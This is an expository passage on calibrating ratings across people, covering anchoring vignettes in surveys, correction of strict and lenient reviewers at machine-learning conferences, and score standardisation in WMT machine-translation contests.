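One common remedy is to standardise each respondent's answers by their own mean and spread. Smith and colleagues warn that this can remove real differences along with the response style, as stretching does under relative utilitarianism. Statistical models of response styles also require assumptions. *Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) compares two widely used models and finds that they define extreme responding in substantially different ways.

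In all these corrections, we try to infer how people use the scale from their answers about different things. This would be easier if everyone also rated the same thing.

### Rating the same fictional people

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fictional person, whom respondents rate on the same scale that they use to rate themselves. King and colleagues wrote five about people who lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has made the same promise, but the government is certain to be re-elected. Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. The other two, Imelda and Toshiro, come between Alison and Moses.

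Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). They also answer the same question about themselves.

Suppose two respondents give these ratings, using only three of the vignettes:

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Second respondent | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

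The first respondent claims more influence, with a 3 against a 2. To correct the answers, we replace each self-rating with its position among that respondent's own ratings of the vignettes. There are seven possible positions:

1. below Moses
2. level with Moses
3. between Moses and Jane
4. level with Jane
5. between Jane and Alison
6. level with Alison
7. above Alison

The first respondent is level with Moses and gets position 2. The second is between Moses and Jane and gets position 3, so the second has more influence. The first respondent gave themselves a higher number because they used the scale generously, and they also gave Moses a 3.

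With *J* vignettes there are 2*J* + 1 positions. The method uses only the order of each respondent's own ratings, so thresholds can be unknown and differ from person to person. The method loses some information when a respondent gives two vignettes the same rating. Someone who gave Moses, Jane and themselves a rating of 2 could be in position 2, 3 or 4. King and colleagues also treat vignettes as tied when a respondent puts them in the wrong order.

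The positions are still only ordinal. We can compare the median positions of two countries, but averaging the positions would assume that all the steps between them are equal.

To get a common unit as well, we need to assume that each respondent's ratings follow a straight line. King and colleagues use this simplified case to explain their method. If the lower of two vignettes counts as 0 and the higher as 1, a respondent's own level is

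(own rating − rating of lower vignette) / (rating of higher vignette − rating of lower vignette)

This looks like the formula for relative utilitarianism, but here 0 and 1 stand for the same two fictional people for every respondent, and adding another item to the survey doesn't move them. (Evaluators of machine-written text have used reference outputs at the ends of a scale for a similar purpose.)

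### China and Mexico

In 2002 the World Health Organization put the questions about political influence to 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three provinces of Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair. Nothing similar had happened in China, but the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did.

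Recoding the answers by position reversed the result. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% placed themselves below Moses.

King and colleagues then estimated the size of the difference with a statistical model. They assumed that each person has an actual level of influence and perceives it with some random error. Thresholds divide the range of influence into the five possible answers and may vary with country, age, sex and education.

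Self-ratings alone can't separate how much influence people have from their thresholds for choosing each answer. If everyone in China had one unit less influence, and also needed one unit less to choose each answer, their answers would stay the same. The vignettes separate the two because Moses's influence is the same whoever reads about him. If Chinese respondents rate him higher than Mexican respondents do, the model estimates lower thresholds for the Chinese respondents.

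| | China compared with Mexico | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings only | +0.670 | 0.082 |
| Corrected with vignettes | −0.364 | 0.090 |

The unit is one standard deviation of perceived influence among people of the same country, age, sex and education. The threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" was about 1.06 units lower in China than in Mexico. The Chinese respondents therefore had less influence than the Mexicans, but the difference in their standards was even larger.

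The model also estimated a level for each vignette. The levels were in the intended order but unevenly spaced. The gap between Imelda and Jane was about seven times the gap between Jane and Toshiro, which is a good reason not to average the positions.

The corrected result is far more plausible than the original, but it can't be checked directly because nobody has an independent measure of political influence. King and colleagues therefore also tried the method on eyesight, which they could test directly. They used surveys that asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across a road. Half of the respondents also took an eye-chart test.

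The eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision than the Slovaks. On average, they could see from 6 metres what a person with normal eyesight could see from 10.8 metres. For the Slovaks, the distance was 8.0 metres. The self-ratings showed practically no difference between the countries (0.013 units, with a standard error of 0.053). After correction, the Chinese ratings were worse by 0.463 units, with the same standard error. The eye chart uses a different scale, so it confirms the direction of the correction but not its size.

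### The two assumptions

The method assumes that respondents rate themselves and the vignette characters by the same standard, which King and colleagues call response consistency. This assumption could fail if people who feel inferior to the characters set a higher bar for themselves before claiming "a lot of say", or if respondents rate strangers generously out of politeness. Such politeness could explain why some of the 40% placed themselves below Moses.

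The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. King and colleagues found an example of how this can fail. They had considered asking people to rate the health of someone who can run 20 kilometres, but in trial interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought that anyone who would even consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

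The easiest check on equivalence is whether respondents put the vignettes in the same order. Salomon, Tandon and Murray, in *Comparability of self rated health*, asked people in six countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, to rate vignettes about mobility. They took consistent rankings as evidence that people understood the vignettes in the same way. But people can agree on an order and still disagree about how far apart the vignettes are. A stricter test is whether the perceived gap between two vignettes varies systematically with age, sex, education or country.

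Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, applied this test to people aged 50 and over at sites in four African and four Asian countries. Of these people, 9,375 rated vignettes about mobility and 8,788 rated vignettes about memory and learning. The average ratings of the mobility vignettes were in the intended order at all eight sites, but the stricter test rejected equivalence between countries. Within countries, equivalence held in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, but failed in Tanzania and most of the Asian countries.

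Testing response consistency requires an objective measure of the respondents' own health. At three of the sites, interviewers had timed people walking four metres, measured their grip strength and tested their memory. Hirve and colleagues used these results to estimate the thresholds that people applied to their own health, and found that they differed from the thresholds people applied to the vignettes. This part of the study was much smaller, with 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition. Hirve and colleagues concluded that vignettes could not be used to correct the self-ratings across these countries.

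The assumptions can also fail within one country. *Slipping anchor?* tested both on mobility and cognition data from a long-running survey of older people in England. The tests rejected vignette equivalence for both mobility and cognition. The main test also rejected response consistency for both, but a weaker test with less demanding assumptions did not reject it for cognition.

The main test assumes that the objective measures capture every difference in health that is related to characteristics such as age or education. If older people have more pain when they walk, and a stopwatch doesn't register it, the test will count a real difference in health as inconsistent use of the scale. Some of the rejections may therefore be wrong.

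The test of equivalence errs in the opposite direction, by missing some differences in how people understand the vignettes. If everyone in one country imagines each character as healthier than people elsewhere do, and by the same amount, the gaps between characters stay the same and the test detects no problem. The correction would then be wrong, because it would treat the difference in understanding as a difference in thresholds. Jevons saw the same difficulty in comparing different people's minds.

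More favourable evidence comes from *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2011), which compared Irish students' opinions of their own drinking with more objective reports of it. The best-fitting model assumed response consistency and used vignettes to correct the opinions, which brought them closer to the reports. However, students in one country are probably more likely to read a description the same way than pensioners in eight countries are. The method seems most trustworthy among people who already have much in common, which is a problem because it is meant to compare distant cultures.

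### Current practice

Researchers still use vignettes, including in large international surveys, but now write them more carefully. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study from 2026, used four vignettes with a five-point scale, in random order for each respondent. The characters had common Swedish names. The descriptions covered fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming any disease, because earlier research suggested that general descriptions are less likely to violate the two assumptions.

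Vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring. For this reason, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures in place of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. In separate work on response styles, a basic open question is whether extreme and midpoint responding are opposite ends of one tendency or two separate ones. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*, a 2025 simulation study, examines this question.

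### From describable states to strength of preference

In the example of raters P, Q and R, B beat A only if *k*, the number of P's points equal to one of Q's or R's, was more than 2.5. Scores on shared reference items can supply *k*. Suppose all three raters also score two reference outputs, and P puts them 8 points apart. If Q and R put them 4 points apart, *k* is 8/4 = 2 and A wins. If they put them only 2 points apart, *k* is 4 and B wins. This assumes that each rater's scores rise linearly with quality and that all three see the same difference in quality between the reference outputs.

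That assumption is reasonable for the accuracy of two translations. Eyesight and mobility can also be described, so a well-written vignette can give everyone roughly the same thing to rate. The tests show that this is difficult in practice, but also that researchers can look for failures.

A vignette is harder to write for how much somebody wants a candidate to win. A survey could describe a voter who would give up a week's wages for a win and ask respondents whether they feel more or less strongly than that, but respondents may imagine very different strengths of feeling because a week's wages mean more to a poor voter than to a rich one. If the vignette just says that the voter cares a great deal, each respondent has to decide how much that is, which is the original problem. We could agree to treat the sacrifice as equal for everyone, but that would be a convention of the kind List describes,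 and no rating of the vignette could confirm it.

*Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) combines vignettes with choices between gambles. Participants rate the life satisfaction of fictional characters from 0 to 10, which shows how they use the scale. They also choose between gambles on the same life situations, which reveals their utilities, but only up to rescaling, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Adding these utilities across participants would still require a further assumption, such as that moving from the worst described life to the best is worth the same to everyone.

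## Conference peer review: calibrating strict and lenient reviewers

Everyone who answers a vignette survey rates the same fictional people, which gives researchers a link between one person's scale and another's. The reviewers of a large scientific conference have much less in common, because each of them reads only a few of the papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 26,600 submissions in 2026. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, note that a paper at such a conference typically gets three to five scores, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and that the average strongly influences the decision. (Adding up the scores would favour papers that happened to get more reviews.)

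These decisions are not very reproducible. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a randomised experiment from 2021 at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected after a second round of reviews. Some of this inconsistency is disagreement about merit, but some may come from reviewers who agree about a paper and use the scale differently, and that part seems correctable.

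### When a constant no longer cancels

In the example of P, Q and R, a stricter Q lowered every output's total by 3 points but left the order unchanged. The order stayed the same only because Q scored all three outputs. Suppose instead that reviewers F and G read two papers each.

| | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 6 | |
| G | 7 | | 8 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **6** | **8** |

Y ranks first, but G also gave W 3 points more than F did. If G is consistently 3 points more lenient than F, then G's 8 for Y is equivalent to a 5 from F, and X is the better paper.

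A paper's average score is its quality, plus the average leniency of its reviewers, plus the average of their random errors. If the same people review papers X and Y, their leniency cancels when the averages are compared. Otherwise, X's lead over Y includes the difference in average leniency between the two panels. Comparing averages from different panels therefore requires level comparability as well as unit comparability.

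Telling reviewers what the numbers mean doesn't guarantee that they will use the scale the same way. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites an example from NeurIPS 2016, taken from a survey by Nihar Shah, who studies peer review. The organisers asked reviewers to reserve scores of 3 or better for the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave such a score. This would have done no harm if everyone had been equally generous, but the reviewers probably didn't all ignore the instruction to the same extent.

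### Bias and stretch

The simplest model gives each reviewer a single number, called a bias or an offset:

score of reviewer *r* for paper *i* = *q*ᵢ + *b*ᵣ + random error

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality of the paper and *b*ᵣ is the reviewer's bias, which is positive for lenient reviewers and negative for strict ones. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a popular version, which the Swiss National Science Foundation uses for grant proposals. This version assumes that qualities, biases and errors all follow bell curves.

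A more flexible model also lets reviewers differ in how far they spread their scores:

score of reviewer *r* for paper *i* = *a*ᵣ*q*ᵢ + *b*ᵣ + random error

with a positive stretch *a*ᵣ for each reviewer. These are the separate rescalings of Sen's theorem, with one important difference. Now there is a common quality behind the scores, so the *a*ᵣ and *b*ᵣ are facts that one can hope to estimate.

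If there are no random errors, we can compare two reviewers' biases using one shared paper, as we did for F and G with W. We need two shared papers to compare their stretch as well. Suppose F gives W a 4 and X a 6, while G gives them a 3 and a 7. Two of F's points then equal four of G's, so we can convert G's scores to F's scale by subtracting 3, halving the result and adding 4. If G gave a third paper a 9, F would have given it a 7.

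*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) shows when such links are enough to recover the quality of every paper. Once F and G are on the same scale, we can treat them as one reviewer who has read all the papers either of them read. A third reviewer who shares one paper with F and a different one with G therefore shares two with the pair, so we can convert this reviewer's scores too. Tan and colleagues prove that repeating this step recovers all the qualities, whatever the scores, if it ends with a single group whose members have together reviewed every paper. If it doesn't, some sets of scores are consistent with more than one set of qualities. Even when the method recovers all the qualities, the zero point and unit of the common scale remain undetermined, but these don't affect the order of the papers. A conference can connect two separate groups by asking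 someone in one to review two papers from the other.

The links are probably weakest between research fields, because conferences match reviewers to papers by subject. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. A paper's topic helped to predict acceptance even after accounting for its average score and the year. Among papers with an average near 5, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. Those are the extremes, and some of the gap comes from pooling six years. In 2026 alone, the typical difference between two topics at the same score was about 6 percentage points.

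This doesn't show that the conference treated any topic unfairly. The area chairs, who make recommendations based on the reviews, may know that a 5 means more in one field than in another and correct for it. Or they may be reacting to something in the written reviews. Xu and colleagues complain that outsiders can't tell, because the published process mentions no shared papers or other procedure for connecting the fields' scales.

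### Too few papers per reviewer

Random errors make a single shared paper a poor guide. Suppose that every score contains an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The raw comparison of X and Y contains two such errors, one in each score, plus the difference *D* in leniency between F and G. Correcting for leniency removes *D* but brings in two further errors, from F's and G's scores for W. The expected squared errors are

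without correction: 2 + *D*²

with correction: 2 + 2 = 4

so the correction helps only if *D* is larger than about 1.4 points. If F and G shared *n* papers, the corrected figure would fall to 2 + 2/*n*. Reviewers whose leniency differs by half a point would need more than eight shared papers before correcting was worthwhile, and many conference reviewers don't read eight papers in total. Indirect links through other reviewers help, but they contain errors of their own.

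*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* simulates two settings that differ in how much data there is for estimating each reviewer's bias. In one, modelled on the Swiss grants, 10 reviewers each read 80 of 350 proposals. That gives 800 scores for estimating 350 qualities and 10 biases, with 80 scores per bias. In the other, modelled on a computer-science conference, 1,000 reviewers each read 5 of 1,000 papers. That gives 5,000 scores for estimating 1,000 qualities and 1,000 biases, with 5 scores per bias. If each reviewer also has a stretch, there are 3,000 unknowns.

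Assuming that reviewers' biases follow a bell curve gives some protection against poorly supported estimates, because it pulls them towards zero. Suppose we know the quality of *k* papers, and a reviewer scored them 2 points too high on average. If biases and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of this reviewer's bias is 2*k*/(*k* + 1). That is 1 point after one paper, about 1.7 after five and almost 2 after eighty.

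Cruder methods lack this protection. A common one, which *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) includes in its simulations, subtracts each reviewer's mean from their scores and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose one reviewer gets papers of quality 7, 8 and 9, another gets papers of quality 3, 4 and 5, and both score them exactly right. After subtraction, both sets of scores are −1, 0 and 1, so the paper of quality 7 ranks below the paper of quality 5. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences, as stretching does under relative utilitarianism.

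John Langford, a program chair of ICML in 2012, tried normalisation on real reviews. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote him as saying that he and his colleagues "generally found it significantly harmful". He explained that the papers a reviewer receives vary in quality much more than reviewers vary in strictness, and that each person wrote too few reviews to separate the two. He gave no figures, but his result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

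### What calibration has gained

Some statistical methods do much better than this in simulations. The method of Tan and colleagues finds the reviewer scales and paper qualities that explain the scores with the smallest random errors. It can assume that each reviewer's scores rise with quality in a straight line, or only that they rise. Tan and colleagues compared both versions with raw averages and with two older straight-line methods, one by Roos and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues. In the simulations, each of 1,000 reviewers read 5 of 1,000 papers, and the aim was to find the best 10%. They also used real data from students at the University of Hamburg who had marked each other's homework, where the aim was to find the better half, judged by the teaching assistants' average marks.

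| Share of the best items found | Simulation without random errors | Simulation with random errors | Student homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 40.0% | 39.2% | 80.9% |
| Roos and colleagues | 97.1% | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| Ge and colleagues | 76.2% | 71.5% | 79.4% |
| Tan and colleagues, rising scores | 91.7% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Tan and colleagues, straight lines | 100% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

With real markers, three of the four methods did slightly worse than raw averages, and the best gained 1.3 percentage points on one set of homework. The simulated reviewers must have used the scale very differently from one another, since raw averages missed 60% of the best papers even when nobody made random errors. How much calibration helps depends on whether real reviewers differ that much, and the homework results suggest that the student markers did not.

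*Calibration with confidence* (2015) proposes asking reviewers how sure they are of each score and giving more weight to the scores they are surer of. In simulations, this method came closer to the true values than simple averages or a purely additive correction. But reviewers may also use the confidence scale differently, since some always claim to be confident.

The program chairs of NeurIPS calibrated review scores in 2014 to remove differences in how reviewers interpreted the scale. They returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and concluded from a simulation that decisions were inconsistent mainly because individual scores were subjective. Xu and colleagues put the subjective share of the variance at 50%. *The Review Lottery* (2026) finds something similar at ICLR, where a paper's quality explains between roughly a third and three fifths of the variation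 in scores. Correcting for strictness cannot remove the variation that comes from reviewers disagreeing about a particular paper.

### Rankings from authors and reviewers

Another approach is to look for information that doesn't depend on anyone's use of the scale, such as one person's ranking of several papers.

In 2023, ICML asked authors who had submitted several papers to rank them by quality. Su and colleagues then adjusted the review scores as little as possible to make them agree with the rankings, a procedure they call the Isotonic Mechanism. Suppose an author's four papers have average scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author thinks the third is better than the second. The 7 and the 4 contradict this, so both become 5.5, and the other scores stay the same. Different reviewers probably scored the four papers, but the author has read them all, so the ranking helps compare scores from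 panels that may have no paper in common.

The experiment collected 1,342 rankings covering 2,592 papers. To measure accuracy without knowing the papers' true quality, Su and colleagues picked one review of each paper at random and tested how well it predicted the average of the others. Adjusting the scores to the authors' rankings reduced the mean squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined the opinions of co-authors. This is a substantial gain, but it is relative to a single review, and a conference that averages three or four has already removed some of the error.

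The authors also knew that their rankings would not affect decisions. If a conference used the adjusted scores to accept papers, an author whose papers scored 8 and 5 could rank the weaker one first. Both would then get 6.5, and a conference with a threshold of 6 would accept both. About 59% of the authors surveyed said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted.

ICML's policy for 2026 therefore gives the rankings a smaller role. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference computes the difference between each paper's original and adjusted scores and flags large differences to the area chairs. It doesn't tell them whether the authors think the score is too high or too low. The area chairs can then re-examine the reviews or find another reviewer.

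An alternative is to use reviewers' own rankings, which authors cannot manipulate. Wang and Shi (2025), in *From Authors to Reviewers*, simulated a conference with the 6,538 submissions that ICML had in 2023. Each simulated reviewer had a constant bias, and their scores also reflected how the papers they had read compared directly with one another. Wang and Shi combined the reviewers' rankings into one ranking of all the papers and moved the average scores halfway towards agreement with it.

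| Typical error (root mean square) | No bias | Biases from −2 to 2 | Biases from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | 0.589 | 0.850 | 1.077 |
| Adjusted to reviewers' rankings | 0.614 | 0.752 | 0.888 |
| Adjusted to authors' rankings | 0.555 | 0.787 | 0.984 |
| Adjusted to both | 0.585 | 0.709 | 0.829 |

Reviewers' rankings help when the biases are large and do slight harm when there are none. The figures for authors are optimistic, because the simulated authors ranked their papers perfectly. A few rankings also give little information about thousands of papers. About 1,000 of the 6,538 papers were the favourite of every reviewer who read them, so the rankings could not separate them, and Wang and Shi had to use the average scores.

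*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes that people sort short summaries of papers instead of scoring them. It estimates that sorting ten summaries takes about an hour and scoring one takes about 15 minutes, so a paper could be included in twenty sorts for the same reviewing time as eight scores. Nobody has yet measured how accurately people sort the summaries, and a sort doesn't show how large the gaps between papers are.

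### A rule that always beats guessing

Wang and Shah proved that the gaps between a reviewer's scores contain useful information even without a model of how reviewers use the scale. Many researchers believe that only the rankings are informative in that case.

The analysis starts with the least promising case, in which two reviewers each read one of two papers, and one paper is better than the other. A coin toss decides who reads which. Each reviewer turns quality into a score by some strictly increasing function, so the same person would always give a better paper a higher score. Nothing else limits the functions, and an adversary may choose them. Neither reviewer has read both papers, so there are no rankings, and a method based on rankings can only guess which paper is better.

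Their first theorem is that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case. A deterministic rule always makes the same choice when the assignment and the scores are the same. The obvious one is to pick the paper with the higher score. If quality lies between 0 and 1, reviewer 1 reports it exactly and reviewer 2 adds 1, then reviewer 2's paper always has the higher score. The coin decided which paper reviewer 2 got, so this rule is right half the time.

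Deterministic rules that differ from the obvious one only when the scores are tied fail in the same way. Any other deterministic rule must sometimes pick the paper with the lower score. Suppose it does so when reviewer 1 gives 0.7 and reviewer 2 gives 0.3. The adversary can then choose two reviewers with identical scales, who would both give the better paper 0.7 and the worse one 0.3. The rule is wrong whenever reviewer 1 gets the better paper, which happens half the time, so it is right at most half the time.

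The second theorem says that a randomised rule does beat guessing in every case. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + *w*(gap)) / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two scores and *w* is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One such function is *w*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*). A small gap makes the choice almost a coin toss, and a large one makes the paper with the higher score a strong favourite.

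Suppose reviewer 1 would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while reviewer 2 would give them 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Score of better paper | Score of worse paper | Gap | *w*(gap) | Chance of picking the better paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reads the better paper | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.722 |
| Reviewer 2 reads the better paper | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.357 |

When reviewer 2 reads the better paper, that paper gets the lower score, and the rule picks it only 35.7% of the time. The gap between the scores is smaller in this assignment than in the other, so the rule is less likely to pick the higher score. The coin makes both assignments equally likely, and the rule's average chance of being right is 54.0%. Always picking the higher score would have been right in one assignment and wrong in the other, for an average of 50%.

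To see why the average always exceeds one half, let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the reviewers' functions, *x* the quality of the better paper and *y* that of the worse one. The better paper's lead is *f*₁(*x*) − *f*₂(*y*) under one assignment and *f*₂(*x*) − *f*₁(*y*) under the other. The two leads add up to

[*f*₁(*x*) − *f*₁(*y*)] + [*f*₂(*x*) − *f*₂(*y*)]

Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. (In the example, 0.8 − 0.4 equals 0.1 + 0.3.) At most one of the leads can therefore be negative, and if one is, the other is larger in size. If neither is negative, the rule has at least an even chance under both assignments and a better one under at least one of them. If one is negative, the average chance is

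1/2 + [*w*(larger gap) − *w*(smaller gap)] / 4

which is more than one half because *w* is strictly increasing.

*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020), a short later account, explains the contrast by noting that a deterministic rule always takes the same action on the same ratings, even when the scales make that action wrong. It also connects this to an old puzzle about two envelopes that contain different numbers. Someone who opens one envelope can do better than chance at guessing whether its number is the larger. The statistician Thomas Cover's method is to draw a random number and guess that the number in the open envelope is the larger one if it exceeds the draw, and the smaller one otherwise. If the draw falls between the two numbers, the guess is certain to be right, and otherwise it is right half the time.

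The advantage over guessing can be tiny. If reviewer 2 added 100 points to every score in the example, the average chance of being right would fall to about 0.50001. The randomised rule is robust to miscalibration, but it is less accurate than picking the higher score when the reviewers are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, both reviewers reported the true quality, so picking the higher score would never have failed, but the randomised rule with *w*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*) made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing.

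Suppose half of a large group of reviewers, chosen at random, scores one paper and the other half scores the other. Wang and Shah prove in their third theorem that comparing the means or medians doesn't always beat guessing, however large the group. For instance, a single reviewer with a big enough bias can decide which mean is higher. In their fourth theorem, they prove that you can always beat guessing by pairing reviewers across the two halves, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote. With 100 pairs like the one in the table, the vote would be right about 79% of the time.

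The fifth theorem covers longer lists. It assumes that each reviewer scores two items and that every true order is equally likely. The method starts from a ranking that agrees with every reviewer. Where two neighbouring items could swap without contradicting anyone, it applies the randomised rule to their scores. This finds the complete true order more often than any method that uses only the reviewers' rankings. In simulations the improvement shrank as the number of items grew, and Wang and Shah present the method as a proof of concept.

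### How this fits with the impossibility theorems

Sen's and Morreau's theorems show that when raters' scales may differ freely, their numbers or grades are no more useful than rankings. Wang and Shah allow equally arbitrary scales but still extract some information from the numbers that rankings don't provide.

They can do so because they assume that the papers have a true order which every reviewer would reproduce. Sen and Morreau have to deal with groups whose members rank the items differently. When P prefers A and Q prefers B, and the scores express wishes, there is no better output for a randomised rule to find. If reviewers all agree, on the other hand, even Arrow's conditions cause no trouble, since the group can simply adopt the common ranking. The whole difficulty in Wang and Shah's problem is that nobody has read both papers. (They also show that the result for two papers survives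 random errors in the scores.)

The theorem also assumes that a coin toss decides which reviewer gets which paper. If an organiser always sent the better paper to reviewer 2, the rule would be right only 35.7% of the time, much worse than guessing. Conferences assign papers by expertise, so lenient reviewers may well get systematically better or worse papers, especially if leniency varies by field.

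The randomised rule may choose wrongly in any particular case, so it isn't sound in Morreau's sense. It also violates Sen's condition, because stretching reviewer 2's scores changes each paper's chance of being chosen. The rule guarantees only that the chance of choosing correctly, averaged over the two assignments, is above one half. For more certainty about the two papers in the example, a conference could ask either reviewer to read the other paper as well, which would settle the order on Wang and Shah's assumptions.

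## Machine-written text: translation contests and GPT-3 stories

Like conference reviewers, people who score machine translations each read only part of the material, and some are stricter than others. WMT, a yearly conference that began in 2006 as a workshop on machine translation, runs contests in which teams enter translation systems and human annotators judge a sample of each system's output. For several years the organisers corrected for strict and lenient annotators by standardising each annotator's scores, which made a system's rank depend partly on which other systems had entered.

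### From rankings to standardised scores

Until 2016, WMT's annotators ranked five translations of the same sentence, and a statistical model turned these rankings into an official score for each system. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) points out that rankings don't show how close a good system comes to a perfect translation, and that a system gained an unfair advantage if annotators often happened to compare it with weak rivals. In 2016 WMT also tried direct assessment, in which annotators score one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. The results correlated strongly with the rankings, and direct assessment became the official method in 2017.

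To correct for differences between annotators, WMT standardised their scores:

standardised score = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the annotator's scores spread around their mean. After standardisation, every annotator's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system's result is the average standardised score of its translations.

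To see what this assumes, suppose that an annotator's scores follow a straight line, so that each score is *a* × quality + *b*, with a positive *a*. If the translations in the annotator's batch have an average quality of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the annotator's scores have a mean of *am* + *b* and a standard deviation of *as*. The formula then gives

standardised score = (quality − *m*) / *s*

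Standardising removes the annotator's own *a* and *b*, as intended, but introduces the batch's *m* and *s*. Standardised scores from different annotators are therefore comparable only if the annotators saw similar material.

In an example from Knowles, an annotator gives four translations 25, 50, 50 and 75. The mean is 50, so each 50 becomes a standardised score of 0. If one of the 50s had been a 0, the other would have become 0.39, and if it had been a 100, the other would have become −0.39.

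### What else is on the list

Even when all the raters score the same outputs, standardised totals depend on which outputs are included, as the scores from P, Q and R show. As before, the added output D gets a 5 from P and a 0 from both Q and R.

| Standardised totals | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | |
| With D | 1.90 | 0.35 | 1.12 | −3.37 |

(WMT's version of the standard deviation is slightly larger, which shrinks all the totals in a row by the same proportion.)

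Adding D moves A from last to first, although nobody has changed a score for A, B or C. Q's and R's standard deviations each rise from 0.82 to 3.11, so their preferences for B over A each shrink from 2.45 standardised points to 0.64. P's preference for A over B grows from 2.45 to 2.83, which is more than Q's and R's preferences combined.

Stretching every rater to the same range had a similar effect, but it used only each rater's highest and lowest scores. Standardising uses all of a rater's scores, so even a new score within the existing range can change the result. If Q scored the fourth output 7, Q's range would stay the same, but Q's standard deviation would fall from 0.82 to 0.71 and each of Q's points would count for more.

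### Contest rankings that changed

In WMT's early direct assessments, annotators rated close to comparable material. Each task contained about 100 separate sentences, and almost every task included translations from every system. From 2019, many annotators instead scored sentences in order within a document, to judge them in context. All the sentences in a document came from one system, and a task had room for only a few documents. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian contest, for most pairs of systems, fewer than half of the tasks that included either system included both.

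Knowles recalculated the rankings from 2018 to 2020 without certain translations in the data. If standardising corrected only for differences between annotators, leaving them out should not change the order of the remaining systems.

| Removed from the data | Order changed, separate sentences | Order changed, sentences in context |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 rankings | 18 of 25 rankings |
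| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems with nearly equal scores. But WMT also groups systems by which differences are statistically significant. These groups changed in 10 to 12 of the 25 rankings with context, depending on what Knowles removed, and in at most 3 of the 21 rankings without context.

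Removing data could also make a ranking unstable simply because fewer scores remain. Knowles therefore tried keeping the human translations and lowering their scores instead. In the 2020 English–German contest, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT had originally been in the same group, with AFRL slightly ahead. She left the two systems' scores unchanged and divided only those of the human translations. AFRL was significantly better when she divided by 1.25 or 1.5, but PROMT_NMT was significantly better when she divided by 2.

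Averages of the original scores don't have this problem, because removing one system leaves every other system's average unchanged. But a strict annotator can lower the averages of the systems they score. Knowles suggested that all annotators could score one common set of translations, which would show how each of them used the scale. The common set would serve the same purpose as anchoring vignettes. She warned that annotators might use the scale differently once they moved on to other material.

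She also found that some documents were much harder to translate than others. Annotators didn't score every system on the same documents, so a system could by chance be scored on harder ones, and neither kind of average corrects for this.

### The 2025 contest

By 2025 the official rankings no longer used standardised scores. For most languages, a system's result was the plain average of its scores from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Annotators marked each error as minor or major before giving a score. The organisers expected this to make the scores more reliable, because annotators would have the errors in front of them when they chose a number. The organisers could also study annotators' bias and consistency, because every passage was annotated twice and every annotator completed the same control task once.

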